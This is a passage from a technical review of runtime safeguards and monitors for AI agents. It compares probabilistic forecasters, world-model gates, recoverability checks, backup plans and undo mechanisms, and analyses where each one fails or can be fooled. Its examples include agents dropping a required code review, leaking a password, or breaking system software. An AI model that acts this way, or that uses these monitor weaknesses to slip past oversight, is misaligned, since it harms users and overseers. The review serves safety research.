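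The guarantee also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. A manager who has just refused a request, for example, is probably more likely to refuse it again. If the states don't record earlier refusals, the estimate stays wrong however many runs the company collects. ProbGuard acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't cover errors from poorly chosen states. The recorded runs must also resemble the runs after deployment.

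Finally, the agent has to visit every state often enough. For the household tasks, this takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Driving is harder because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, so small errors in the rare transitions can grow into large errors in the final probability. The developers therefore drop the imaginary observations for driving. This reduces the number of runs needed to between 185 and 1,016, but it weakens the guarantee and makes the model treat every unobserved transition as impossible.

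Their experiments used 30 runs per task or traffic scenario. None of the results therefore carries the guarantee, as the paper states.

### How well ProbGuard worked

The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o mini. In the table, a higher threshold means a stricter monitor.

| Response | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
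| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent at the same threshold prevented more unsafe runs but also prevented most of the work. ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec, but the comparison between them mainly covers resource use and convenience. The comparison doesn't include the rate of unsafe runs under AgentSpec, so the experiment doesn't show how much the forecast adds to a reactive check.

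The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned of every violation in seven scenarios. The warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, and in three scenarios less than a second before. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, a figure the paper's abstract also reports, but ProbGuard raised false alarms on every safe run.

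Because the chain is fixed, ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities in advance and look them up, much as a classical shield looks up its permitted actions. In the household tests, this took less than 50 milliseconds per decision for up to 32 states.

### Predicted risk and avoidable risk

Suppose the purchasing company learns a chain from its assistant's past runs. In U2, where the assistant holds an unapproved reservation with two steps left, it asks the manager 80% of the time and otherwise cancels. The manager approves 90% of requests, and the assistant then always pays. If each run ends with the payment or cancellation, the predicted risk in U2 is

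$$0.8\times 0.1=0.08.$$

The avoidable risk is zero, because the assistant can still cancel. The chain predicts what this assistant will do, and a shield computes what any assistant could still avoid. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the two quantities are

$$\text{predicted}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{predicted}(s'),$$

$$\text{avoidable}(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{avoidable}(s').$$

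Both quantities equal 1 once a violation has occurred and 0 once a run has ended safely. A chain can't provide the second quantity, because it doesn't record which action led to which state. It shows only that U2 leads to an approved reservation 72% of the time, to the dead end U1 8%, and to the idle state 20%. The probabilistic shields described earlier need a Markov decision process because it keeps the agent's choices separate from the environment's responses.

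With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would not intervene in U2, since $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.92. It would intervene in U1, after the manager's refusal, when the assistant can no longer comply. With a threshold of 0.95, it would intervene in U2 every time, even when the assistant was about to cancel. Stopping the assistant there would let the deadline pass and turn an 8% risk of a violation into a certainty. A robot that stops on the porch while the stove is on has the same problem. A warning could help, but it describes the danger and doesn't name the action that avoids it.

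A learned chain also goes out of date when the agent changes. If the company replaces the language model with one that always asks in U2, the risk rises to 0.1, but the chain still predicts 0.08. The winning region stays the same because it depends only on the rules and the environment.

Interventions also change the agent's behaviour, as Ray's experiments with blocked calls showed. ProbGuard doesn't update its chain once monitoring begins. If its warnings made the assistant cancel every time, the real risk would be zero, but the chain would still predict a risk of 0.08 and the warnings would continue. Updating the chain during deployment could cause the opposite problem. After many runs in which a warning led to a cancellation, the predicted risk would fall below the alarm level, the warnings would stop, and the assistant might start asking again. To prevent this, the chain would have to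 include the warnings in its state.

Learning a decision process instead of a chain would separate the assistant's habits from the manager's answers, but only for actions the assistant has tried. If it has never cancelled in U2, its logs contain no evidence that the supplier would accept.

### Predicting consequences with a language model

A chain requires many runs of similar tasks, but an agent that operates a whole computer may face a new task every time. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model as a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of each action.

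The motivating example is an agent setting up a Python project. To make the code run, it changes the system-wide version of Python. This fixes the immediate problem, and a check of the current step would probably allow it. Later, however, system services that depend on the old version stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system.

SafePred first has a language model extract rules from safety documents and merge duplicates. It also adds a general rule that each action must serve the user's task. Before an action runs, the world model receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the rules, the current plan and the most recent steps. It then writes two predictions:

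- **Short-term:** what will change on the screen.
- **Long-term:** whether the action will advance the task, obstruct it, or cause something irreversible.

SafePred makes the long-term prediction as a general judgement rather than simulating each later step, because errors in such simulations tend to accumulate. The world model uses both predictions to determine which rules the action would violate, and this gives a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, SafePred explains the problem, has the agent revise its plan, and requests another action, up to a fixed number of attempts. The published algorithm doesn't specify what happens if they all fail.

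In one test, the agent was going to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would write a placeholder password into the command, where logs could expose it. After receiving SafePred's explanation, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user.

For the purchasing assistant, SafePred could warn against asking in U2 if the supplier's terms appeared in the rules or on the screen. Without them, the world model's prediction would be a guess. Even with them, the model would describe what is likely to happen but wouldn't check that the assistant has a compliant next call for each of the manager's possible answers.

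Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. Their 100 computer tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark cover prompt injection and the agent's own misbehaviour. A second benchmark, WASP, tests prompt injection on websites. HarmonyGuard is a reactive safeguard that also gives the agent feedback.

| Safeguard | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: completed |
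|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These gains are large but provide little evidence about long-term risks. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks and 56 of the OS-Harm tasks as short-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of the 44 long-term tasks without any safeguard and in all 44 with SafePred. An agent with only a general safety prompt also followed them in all 44, though it completed just one task.

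The paper reports that SafePred completed 35.0% of the long-term tasks. That is the rate for all 100 tasks, and it can't be correct for the 44 long-term tasks because no whole number out of 44 gives 35.0%. The other totals imply that SafePred completed 11 of the 44, or 25%, compared with 10 without a safeguard. When the researchers removed long-term prediction from SafePred, the agent followed the rules in 41 tasks and completed 10. The measured benefit of long-term prediction is therefore three more compliant tasks and one more completed task. A language model judged both compliance and completion.

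SafePred also used nearly twice as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took three times as long. To reduce token use and running time, the developers trained a smaller world model on predictions from larger ones. On OS-Harm, it raised compliance from 87% to 94%, but completion only from 22% to 23%. The developers also point out that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations, which makes it hard to measure how well any safeguard handles delayed harm.

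### Learning which states are still recoverable

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2026) comes closer to a classical shield. Its guardrail, ReGuard, learns to predict whether the agent could still avoid a failure if it acted as safely as possible.

The method comes from control theory. A function $\ell(s)$ measures how far the world state $s$ is from failure. For a car, this could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values after a collision. The *safety value* is the smallest margin that occurs during a run if the agent uses the strategy $\pi$ that keeps this margin as large as possible:

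$$V(z)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge 0}\ell(s_t).$$

Here $z$ is a *latent state*, the language model's internal numerical encoding of the text it has received. The latent states with $V(z)\ge 0$ approximate a winning region, since from them the agent can still keep the margin from becoming negative. ReGuard learns a value for each action $a$ from

$$Q(z,a)=\min\big\{\ell(s'),\;\mathbb E[V(z')]\big\},\qquad V(z)=\max_a Q(z,a),$$

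where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next world state and latent state. If the value of the agent's proposed action is positive, the action runs. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with a safer one.

The symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for an average over possible outcomes, where a classical shield would use the worst one. Suppose every safe outcome for the purchasing assistant has a margin of 1 and every violation a margin of $-1$. With a manager who approves 90% of requests, asking in U2 has the value

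$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8.$$

This is positive, so ReGuard would permit the question. Cancelling has a value of 1, and ReGuard would choose it if in control, but ReGuard takes control only when the proposed action has a value of zero or less. If the company gave violations a margin of $-10$, the value of asking would fall to $-0.1$ and ReGuard would cancel instead. The verdict therefore depends on how the designer scales the margin. This example omits the discount that ReGuard applies to distant events in training. Pandya and colleagues mention a worst-case version of the value but use the average.

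Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, learned by trial and error in simulators. In the main test, it steered a car past obstacles using only text descriptions of the car's surroundings.

| Who steers | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controller with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's judgement of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
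| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard was worse at recognizing when it could no longer recover. It identified as unsafe only 56% of the proposed actions after which its own recovery failed. A shield with the same error rate would let the agent enter many unrecoverable states.

Pandya and colleagues also compared lookahead with a one-step check. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the car's next move would cause a failure. They paired it with a recovery model that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout. The pairing did not substantially improve the success rate of the agents it protected, because the classifier flagged danger too late for the car to steer away. ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with all three agents. LlamaGuard alone had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended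 the simulation before the crash.

One recorded run of the shopping test reached a dead end. The agent starts with seven items worth \$469.89 in its cart and can remove at most five before checkout, when the total must be under \$50. Llama 3.1 8B first removed items costing \$68.50, \$23.95 and \$14.47, leaving four that cost \$16.99, \$34.00, \$101.99 and \$209.99. It had two removals left, but even removing the two most expensive items would have left a total of \$50.99. No single removal broke a rule, but the third made it impossible to meet the budget. The agent finished at \$118.98.

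ReGuard chose five removals that left \$40.94 in the cart. It succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts. Without special training, GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and the Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the models, but the test shows that a small model can learn this kind of planning.

ReGuard was less effective when it could only advise a simulated driver. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent. In both cases, the researchers had given ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to convince the driver.

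ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to failure. For the purchasing assistant, the simulator would have to model the manager and the supplier, including the supplier's refusal to cancel at step 7. Building it would therefore mean supplying the missing environment model. ReGuard also learns one fixed safety requirement, so changing the company's rules would generally require retraining.

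### Testing how agents use predictions

Good overall results don't show whether a safeguard's predictions were correct or whether they caused the improvement. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests these questions separately for world models like SafePred's.

Four agents ran under three conditions. Without predictions, each agent worked as usual. With *advice*, it could consult a world model before acting and then decide for itself. With a *gate*, the world model checked each action and blocked those it rated too risky, and the agent then had to propose another. The same language model normally served as both agent and world model.

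HarnessAudit contains digital office tasks with rules about access and information, and IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks. Each cell gives the results without predictions, with advice, and with a gate. The HarnessAudit columns are scores out of 100, and the IS-Bench column gives the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

| Agent | HarnessAudit: safety | HarnessAudit: completion | IS-Bench: safe success |
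|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

In the office tasks, the gate improved the safety score of all four agents, although completion fell noticeably for two of them. In the household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini and probably harmed GLM. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never called the world model in the household tasks, so the predictions can't explain why its safe success fell from 27.5% to 22.0% in the advice condition.

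The gate was expensive. It increased token use more than sixfold in the office tasks and threefold in the household tasks.

World models' advice had little effect on safety, even when agents reacted to it. In the office tasks, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0% to 20%. Advice lowered Qwen's safety score by 3.4 to 5.9 points with each of three world models.

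### Are the predictions reliable?

To measure the predictions alone, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and a proposed action. Each model predicted whether that action, or one a given number of steps later, would be risky. The researchers varied how much they told the models about the rules, and whether the models predicted the result directly or step by step.

Many models achieved high accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions, which can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that labels everything safe is 95% accurate and detects no risks. For several models, the share of risks detected dropped sharply after the first step, although the decline wasn't steady for every model. Direct and step-by-step prediction both had this problem, so avoiding long simulations, as SafePred does, doesn't solve it.

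However, the test measures predicted risk, while a safeguard must determine whether the agent can still avoid a violation. Suppose the purchasing assistant asks its question in U2 and the manager says yes in the recorded run. If a world model had predicted a violation, the test would count a false alarm, even though a classical shield would also have refused the question. A model could also correctly predict a violation that the agent still had several ways to avoid.

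### Do the predictions shape the action?

In the last set of tests, Zhao and colleagues changed what the gate returned. When they replaced the explanations with unrelated text, Qwen's safety score in the office tasks rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains don't have to come from the content of the predictions.

Four of the five alterations damaged or removed the explanation but kept the world model's judgement of whether the action was risky, which controlled the gate. Qwen's result therefore shows that a gate can protect an agent without a useful explanation, and that the explanation helps the agent finish its task. It doesn't show that the prediction had no influence. Gemini also became less safe when its explanations were missing or unrelated.

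The fifth alteration reversed the judgement, so the gate blocked actions that the world model classified as safe and admitted those it classified as risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. The safety score counts violations, so an agent that completes almost nothing can still score very well.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with the actual result of trying the action in a copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, while the scores of Qwen and GLM barely changed. All three models still committed violations, partly because knowing the actual result of one action doesn't make later actions safe.

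Two runs show how a prediction can fail to help. In one, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, so it proposed pouring again. Nothing had changed, but the world model now estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action and the run failed its safety check. In the other run, an agent received a forecast of zero risk for a compliance report, took this as confirmation and filed the report. The evaluator recorded an access violation.

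### What the study means for the earlier systems

The results weaken SafePred's broader claim that predicting consequences makes agents both safer and more successful. The gate did not noticeably raise completion for any agent in either set of tasks. This may be because these agents already completed most of their tasks, so they had less room to improve than GPT-4o, which completed only 22% of its OS-Harm tasks without a safeguard.

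The study doesn't overturn SafePred's own measurements, because it used different tasks and agents, and its gate requests a new action but has no separate step for revising the plan. That step may matter, since the agent followed the rules in all 44 long-term tasks with it and in 41 when SafePred's developers removed it.

Zhao and colleagues cite ProbGuard but didn't test it, and it calculates probabilities from counted transitions instead of relying on a language model's judgement. Their results on advice are still a reason to be cautious about ProbGuard's warnings, which the agent can also ignore. They didn't test ReGuard either. In the driving tests, ReGuard replaced an unsafe action with its own, so its protection didn't depend on the agent using a prediction well.

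## Requiring a checked way out before each call

ReGuard learns to estimate whether an agent could still recover. A safeguard that already has a plan for reaching safety can instead test that plan and allow a call only if the plan would still work after it. This takes much less computation than finding the whole winning region, because the safeguard checks only one plan from one state.

### Simulating the call and then the plan

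Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed this rule for robots. One controller has learned the task. A second controller, the *backup*, only has to bring the robot safely to rest and keep it there. For a running robot, the backup slows it down until it stands upright. Before each action, the safeguard does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action to find the next state.
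2. From that state, it simulates the backup for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated robot comes to rest without entering an unsafe state, the real robot takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the real robot takes the backup's action for the current state.

A state is *recoverable* if the backup succeeds from it. Bastani assumes that every action has exactly one known outcome. A tool call can have several, so the plan must work after each of them. Let $b(s)$ be the backup's action in state $s$, and let $I$ be a set of safe states in which the backup can keep the system forever. With $\mathrm{Safe}$ and $\mathrm{Post}$ as in the classical shield's calculation, the recoverable states are

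$$\mathrm{Rec}_0=I,\qquad \mathrm{Rec}_{k+1}=I\cup\{s\in\mathrm{Safe}\mid \mathrm{Post}(s,b(s))\subseteq\mathrm{Rec}_k\}.$$

The safeguard admits action $a$ in state $s$ only if $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq\mathrm{Rec}_N$.

Safety follows by induction, provided the run starts in a recoverable state. If the safeguard admits the proposed action, the next state is recoverable because the test confirmed it. If the safeguard runs the backup's action instead, the next state is recoverable because the backup plan worked from the current state and its remaining steps still work from the next one. Every state in the run is therefore recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe. The backup rarely has to finish, since the agent takes over again as soon as one of its proposals passes.

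### The purchasing assistant with a backup plan

Suppose the plan is "wait if nothing is reserved, otherwise cancel". The assistant may reserve from the idle state because the supplier accepts a cancellation in the next step. In U2, the safeguard blocks the assistant from asking the manager, because a "no" would lead to U1, where the plan requests a cancellation and the supplier refuses it. After blocking the question, the safeguard must send the cancellation itself, as a classical shield would.

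These verdicts match the classical shield's except in A2, where the assistant has an approved reservation and two steps left. The shield lets the assistant wait, because the assistant can still pay in A1. The safeguard with the backup plan blocks waiting, because cancelling in A1 would be too late. A better plan, "pay if the reservation is approved, otherwise cancel", removes this difference and makes all six winning states recoverable.

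The shield checks whether at least one action keeps the agent safe, while the simpler safeguard checks only whether the plan's action does. Every recoverable state is therefore a winning state, but under a poor plan, many winning states are not recoverable. Some plan always covers the whole winning region, though finding it can still require solving the game.

The simpler safeguard reduces computation most when the assistant does several things at once. A joint shield for ten purchases has to handle up to 282 million states, while the safeguard simulates the plan only from the combined state the assistant is about to enter. It would also detect the earlier conflict in which the assistant must pay for one item and cancel another in the same step. When each call has only one possible outcome, Bastani's check takes time proportional to $N$. If the check runs out of time, it can safely treat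 the state as unrecoverable. When calls have several possible outcomes, however, the number of simulated runs can grow exponentially with $N$.

The safeguard's environment model can also be smaller, because it only has to cover the outcomes of the proposed call and the calls in the plan. For the purchasing assistant, the model must still include the supplier's cancellation terms.

Bastani's experiment, in which a controller had to move a cart while balancing a pole on it, shows how much the safeguard depends on its backup plan. On its own, the learned controller kept the pole up in runs of the length it had trained on, but was almost never in a safe state when the runs were five times longer. With the safeguard, the system stayed safe at both lengths. When Bastani removed the part of the backup that brings a moving cart to rest, the system was still safe but the cart barely moved, because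 the safeguard could allow only states that were already at rest.

A backup can also be safe but unhelpful, like braking before an obstacle, which avoids a collision but doesn't get the car past it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed response with a short search for recoverable steps that also advance the task. Over 13 benchmarks, its safeguard intervened 76% less often than the original method, and the agents earned 29% more reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relaxes the requirement of exact knowledge of the system by learning how it behaves and accepting states that are recoverable with high probability.

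### Witnesses for new subgoals

A language-model agent often changes its plan during a run, and a new subgoal can lead to calls that nobody intended. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) therefore check each subgoal before the agent may pursue it.

In the paper's example, an agent is diagnosing a failed software deployment. It may select unreviewed code, record a review, and send customer traffic to the selected code, but unreviewed code must never receive that traffic. After selecting the code, the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review. The safeguard rejects this new goal before the agent can send any traffic to the code.

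The agent must submit a *witness* with each proposed subgoal. The witness contains evidence that the subgoal stays within the approved task, and it is valid only for the current rules, plan and observed state. Let $t$ be the calls so far, $K$ the set of call sequences the subgoal could produce, $L$ the permitted sequences and $B$ the forbidden states. The central condition is

$$\forall u\in K\;\;\forall v\preceq u:\quad tv\in L\;\wedge\;\mathrm{Post}(s,v)\cap B=\emptyset,$$

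where $v\preceq u$ means that $v$ is a beginning of $u$. In words, every step of every modelled continuation must be permitted and safe. The subgoal also may not use more resources than its parent or drop an unfinished duty, and completing it must achieve what the parent needs. A second check just before each call confirms that the witness is still current.

Bastani's test needs only one plan that works, whereas this condition covers everything the agent might do under the subgoal. It can therefore reject a subgoal because of an option the agent would never have used. After a rejection, the safeguard has no backup plan to run and only withholds further calls.

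The safety theorem states that the executed calls always form a permitted sequence and never cause a forbidden state in the model. It depends on eight assumptions. The most important are that every relevant call passes through the safeguard and runs exactly as checked, that the model covers all outcomes, and that neither the rules nor the state changes between the check and the call. The theorem covers only one user and one approved task. It doesn't cover forbidden states caused by outside events, such as a deadline that expires while the safeguard is withholding calls.

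In a second theorem, Zhu and Wang state that the required result holds if the agent properly closes the whole task. They don't guarantee that the agent will do so. It may fail to find an acceptable plan, or the checker may be unable to decide and therefore block the calls.

In 48 test cases where the agent drifted from its task, the system allowed no forbidden state, and it completed all 48 matching harmless cases. A strong comparison system that checked complete call sequences missed 11 of the drifted cases. These 11 involved resources, outdated information or improperly combined subgoals. Zhu and Wang built the cases around the kinds of violation their system detects, so the results mainly confirm that the software follows the theory.

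The software also covers less than the theory, because it gives each call a single fixed outcome. It could not represent the manager's "yes" and "no" as two possible results of asking. It would have to treat a refusal as an outside change, which suspends the run until a new check, and by then the purchasing assistant would already be in U1. Combining subgoals also takes a lot of computation. Four subgoals of three calls each can interleave in 369,600 ways if nothing fixes their order, and the software stops above 4,096.

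### Keeping core systems reachable

A general condition can sometimes protect the way out without a separate plan for each situation. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* proposes one for agents that can isolate computers and revoke accounts in response to cyberattacks. If such an agent cuts off the login service or the monitoring system, the security team may be unable to notice and reverse the mistake. The proposed safeguard, Agent-Lock, keeps a map of network connections and blocks any sequence of actions predicted to disconnect one of these core systems.

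Suppose two network paths lead to the login service, and the agent may shut down either one but not both. A monitor with a current map of the network can enforce this rule one call at a time, because refusing the second shutdown keeps the service connected. If a path can also fail on its own, the monitor needs lookahead, because the first shutdown would leave the service dependent on a single path that no safeguard can keep from failing.

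Agent-Lock also requires each proposed action to name a rollback plan, such as reconnecting an isolated computer, but none of its stated rules checks whether that plan would work. On 50 synthetic incidents, the safeguard reduced harmful actions from 14% to 0% in benign cases and from 22% to 0% in adversarial ones, while successful responses to real threats fell from 98% to 94%. These experiments tested only the checks on individual plans. Addington left tests of long action sequences for later, so the reachability condition has no experimental support yet.

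### Running the call on a copy first

If developers can copy the system an agent acts on, a safeguard can run the proposed call on the copy and inspect the result. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this for agents that must repair a system that already breaks the rules, such as an overloaded power grid. A safeguard that admitted only calls ending in full compliance would block the first step of any repair that takes more than one call.

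SiLR therefore compares the overloads before and after the call. Let $S(s)$ be the set of overloaded lines in state $s$ and $\sigma_i(s)$ the severity of the overload on line $i$. A valid call that leads from $s$ to $\hat s$ in the copy passes if

$$S(\hat s)\subseteq S(s)\quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_i(\hat s)\le\max\big(1.05\,\sigma_i(s),\;\sigma_i(s)+0.001\big)\;\text{ for all } i\in S(s).$$

The call must not overload a new line or make an existing overload noticeably worse. Checking only the total overload would not be enough. If two lines' overloads change from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though one line's overload has almost doubled.

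The main tests used 24 simulated grid failures that a planning program had shown to be repairable in several steps. The table gives the number of repaired runs, first for three selected failures and then for all 24.

| A call passes if | Three failures | All 24 failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| It completes the repair | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload doesn't rise by more than 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
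| It overloads no new line | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| It passes SiLR's full test | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

By design, SiLR checks only the state right after the call. This works well here because a rejected call leaves the real grid unchanged, and the agent can make up to three proposals per step. As long as the real system behaves like the copy, no new line becomes overloaded. But the permitted worsening of 5% per step can compound, so an existing overload could be up to 48% worse after eight steps ($1.05^8\approx1.48$).

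The test also doesn't guarantee a repair. In a second simulator, which models building energy use, the language model Gemma 3 12B succeeded in only 10 of 15 runs. In the scenario where it got stuck, SiLR had admitted all its proposals. Zhou and colleagues also examined 689 harder grid failures and found a complete repair for each in which every step passes. So a compliant route exists at the start, but an admitted first step could still lead away from it.

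A trial run would not prevent the purchasing assistant's dead end, because a one-step test allows the question in U2. A company could run the trial on a copy of its own database, but it can't copy its manager or its supplier.

### Holding calls back and undoing them

Database *transactions* offer another way out. A transaction groups several operations so that either all take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. If the result meets the task's conditions, the transaction *commits* and its effects become final. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state or runs *compensating actions*, such as cancelling a booking. *SagaLLM* (2025) uses compensating actions for groups of agents and records which steps depend on which others, so that it can reverse the steps in a suitable order.

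*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the need for undo by delaying effects. Changes to local files go into a temporary copy, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, the system examines the whole task and either releases everything or discards it. Suppose an agent reads logs that contain a password, summarizes them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks ordinary, but Cordon records that the message derives from the password and can stop it. Because Cordon decides after the agent has written the message, it avoids the prediction that a safeguard at the first step would need.

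Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 of its developers' test workflows, while safeguards modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. The developers designed both the workflows and the comparison safeguards, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The developers promise rollback only for local changes that pass through Cordon. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can record it and help with compensation, but can't recall it.

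Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, classify effects by whether the system can reverse or delay them. A travel agent's hotel reservation runs immediately, since the agent can cancel it later, perhaps for a fee. The confirmation email waits until all the bookings have succeeded. Similar distinctions apply to other calls:

| Effect | What remains possible afterwards | What a safeguard can do beforehand |
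|---|---|---|
| Change to a file or database | Restore the old version | Make the change in a copy |
| Reservation or refundable purchase | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee | Check the cancellation terms |
| Sent message | Send a correction | Hold the message |
| Settled payment | Ask for the money back | Hold or only authorize the payment |
| Disclosed data | Replace exposed passwords, but not recall the data | Withhold the data |

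In a test with emails, holding them back worked much better than compensating after they were sent. In 500 trials, the task failed or the system abandoned it, so the email should not have gone out. Compensation alone still let 400 of these emails out, while Atomix released none. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in trials where sending was correct. Two other methods that held emails back did equally well. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails got out, so the guarantee depends on someone classifying every tool correctly.

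Holding calls until the end of the task also has limits. If a task contains two irreversible calls, Mohammadi and colleagues can't ensure that both succeed or neither does, because the second may fail after the first has been sent. A safeguard also can't hold the purchasing assistant's question until the end of the task, because the manager could then never approve the purchase.

### When undo makes a refusal harmless

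Reliable undo is a backup plan that makes every compliant state recoverable, provided the safeguard can always return to the state before the task, in time and without breaking a rule, and can stay there safely. The safeguard then only has to check whether the next call itself breaks a rule, because after any refusal it can undo the earlier steps and stop.

For example, if the supplier accepted cancellations at both steps, the assistant could safely ask in U2 and cancel after a refusal. But the safeguard would have to send the cancellation if the assistant didn't.

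Undoing an action can't repair a safety violation that has already happened. A refund returns the money from an unapproved payment, but the assistant has still broken Rule 1. Undoing it may also break a rule. For example, if the user has revoked the assistant's permission to send messages, it can't send a correction to an earlier email.

Other people and systems may also act on an effect before the agent reverses it. In Atomix, a hotel sees a reservation immediately and may turn away another guest before the cancellation arrives. When a second agent has built on the first agent's work, undoing the first agent's steps can require changes to the second's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem. It proposes that companies classify actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and require explicit authorization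 for the last kind.

Few systems offer any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments and deletions. Systems that do offer undo don't necessarily test it in advance. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM and the similar system STRATUS don't present the recovery path for checking before a call runs. POLAR aims to do so, but the evaluated version doesn't simulate the complete state after a call.

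A safeguard that relies on undo must therefore check, before each call, that the undo will still work after every possible outcome of that call. If the safeguard checked only that an undo exists, the purchasing assistant's cancellation tool would pass, even though the tool stops working at step 7.
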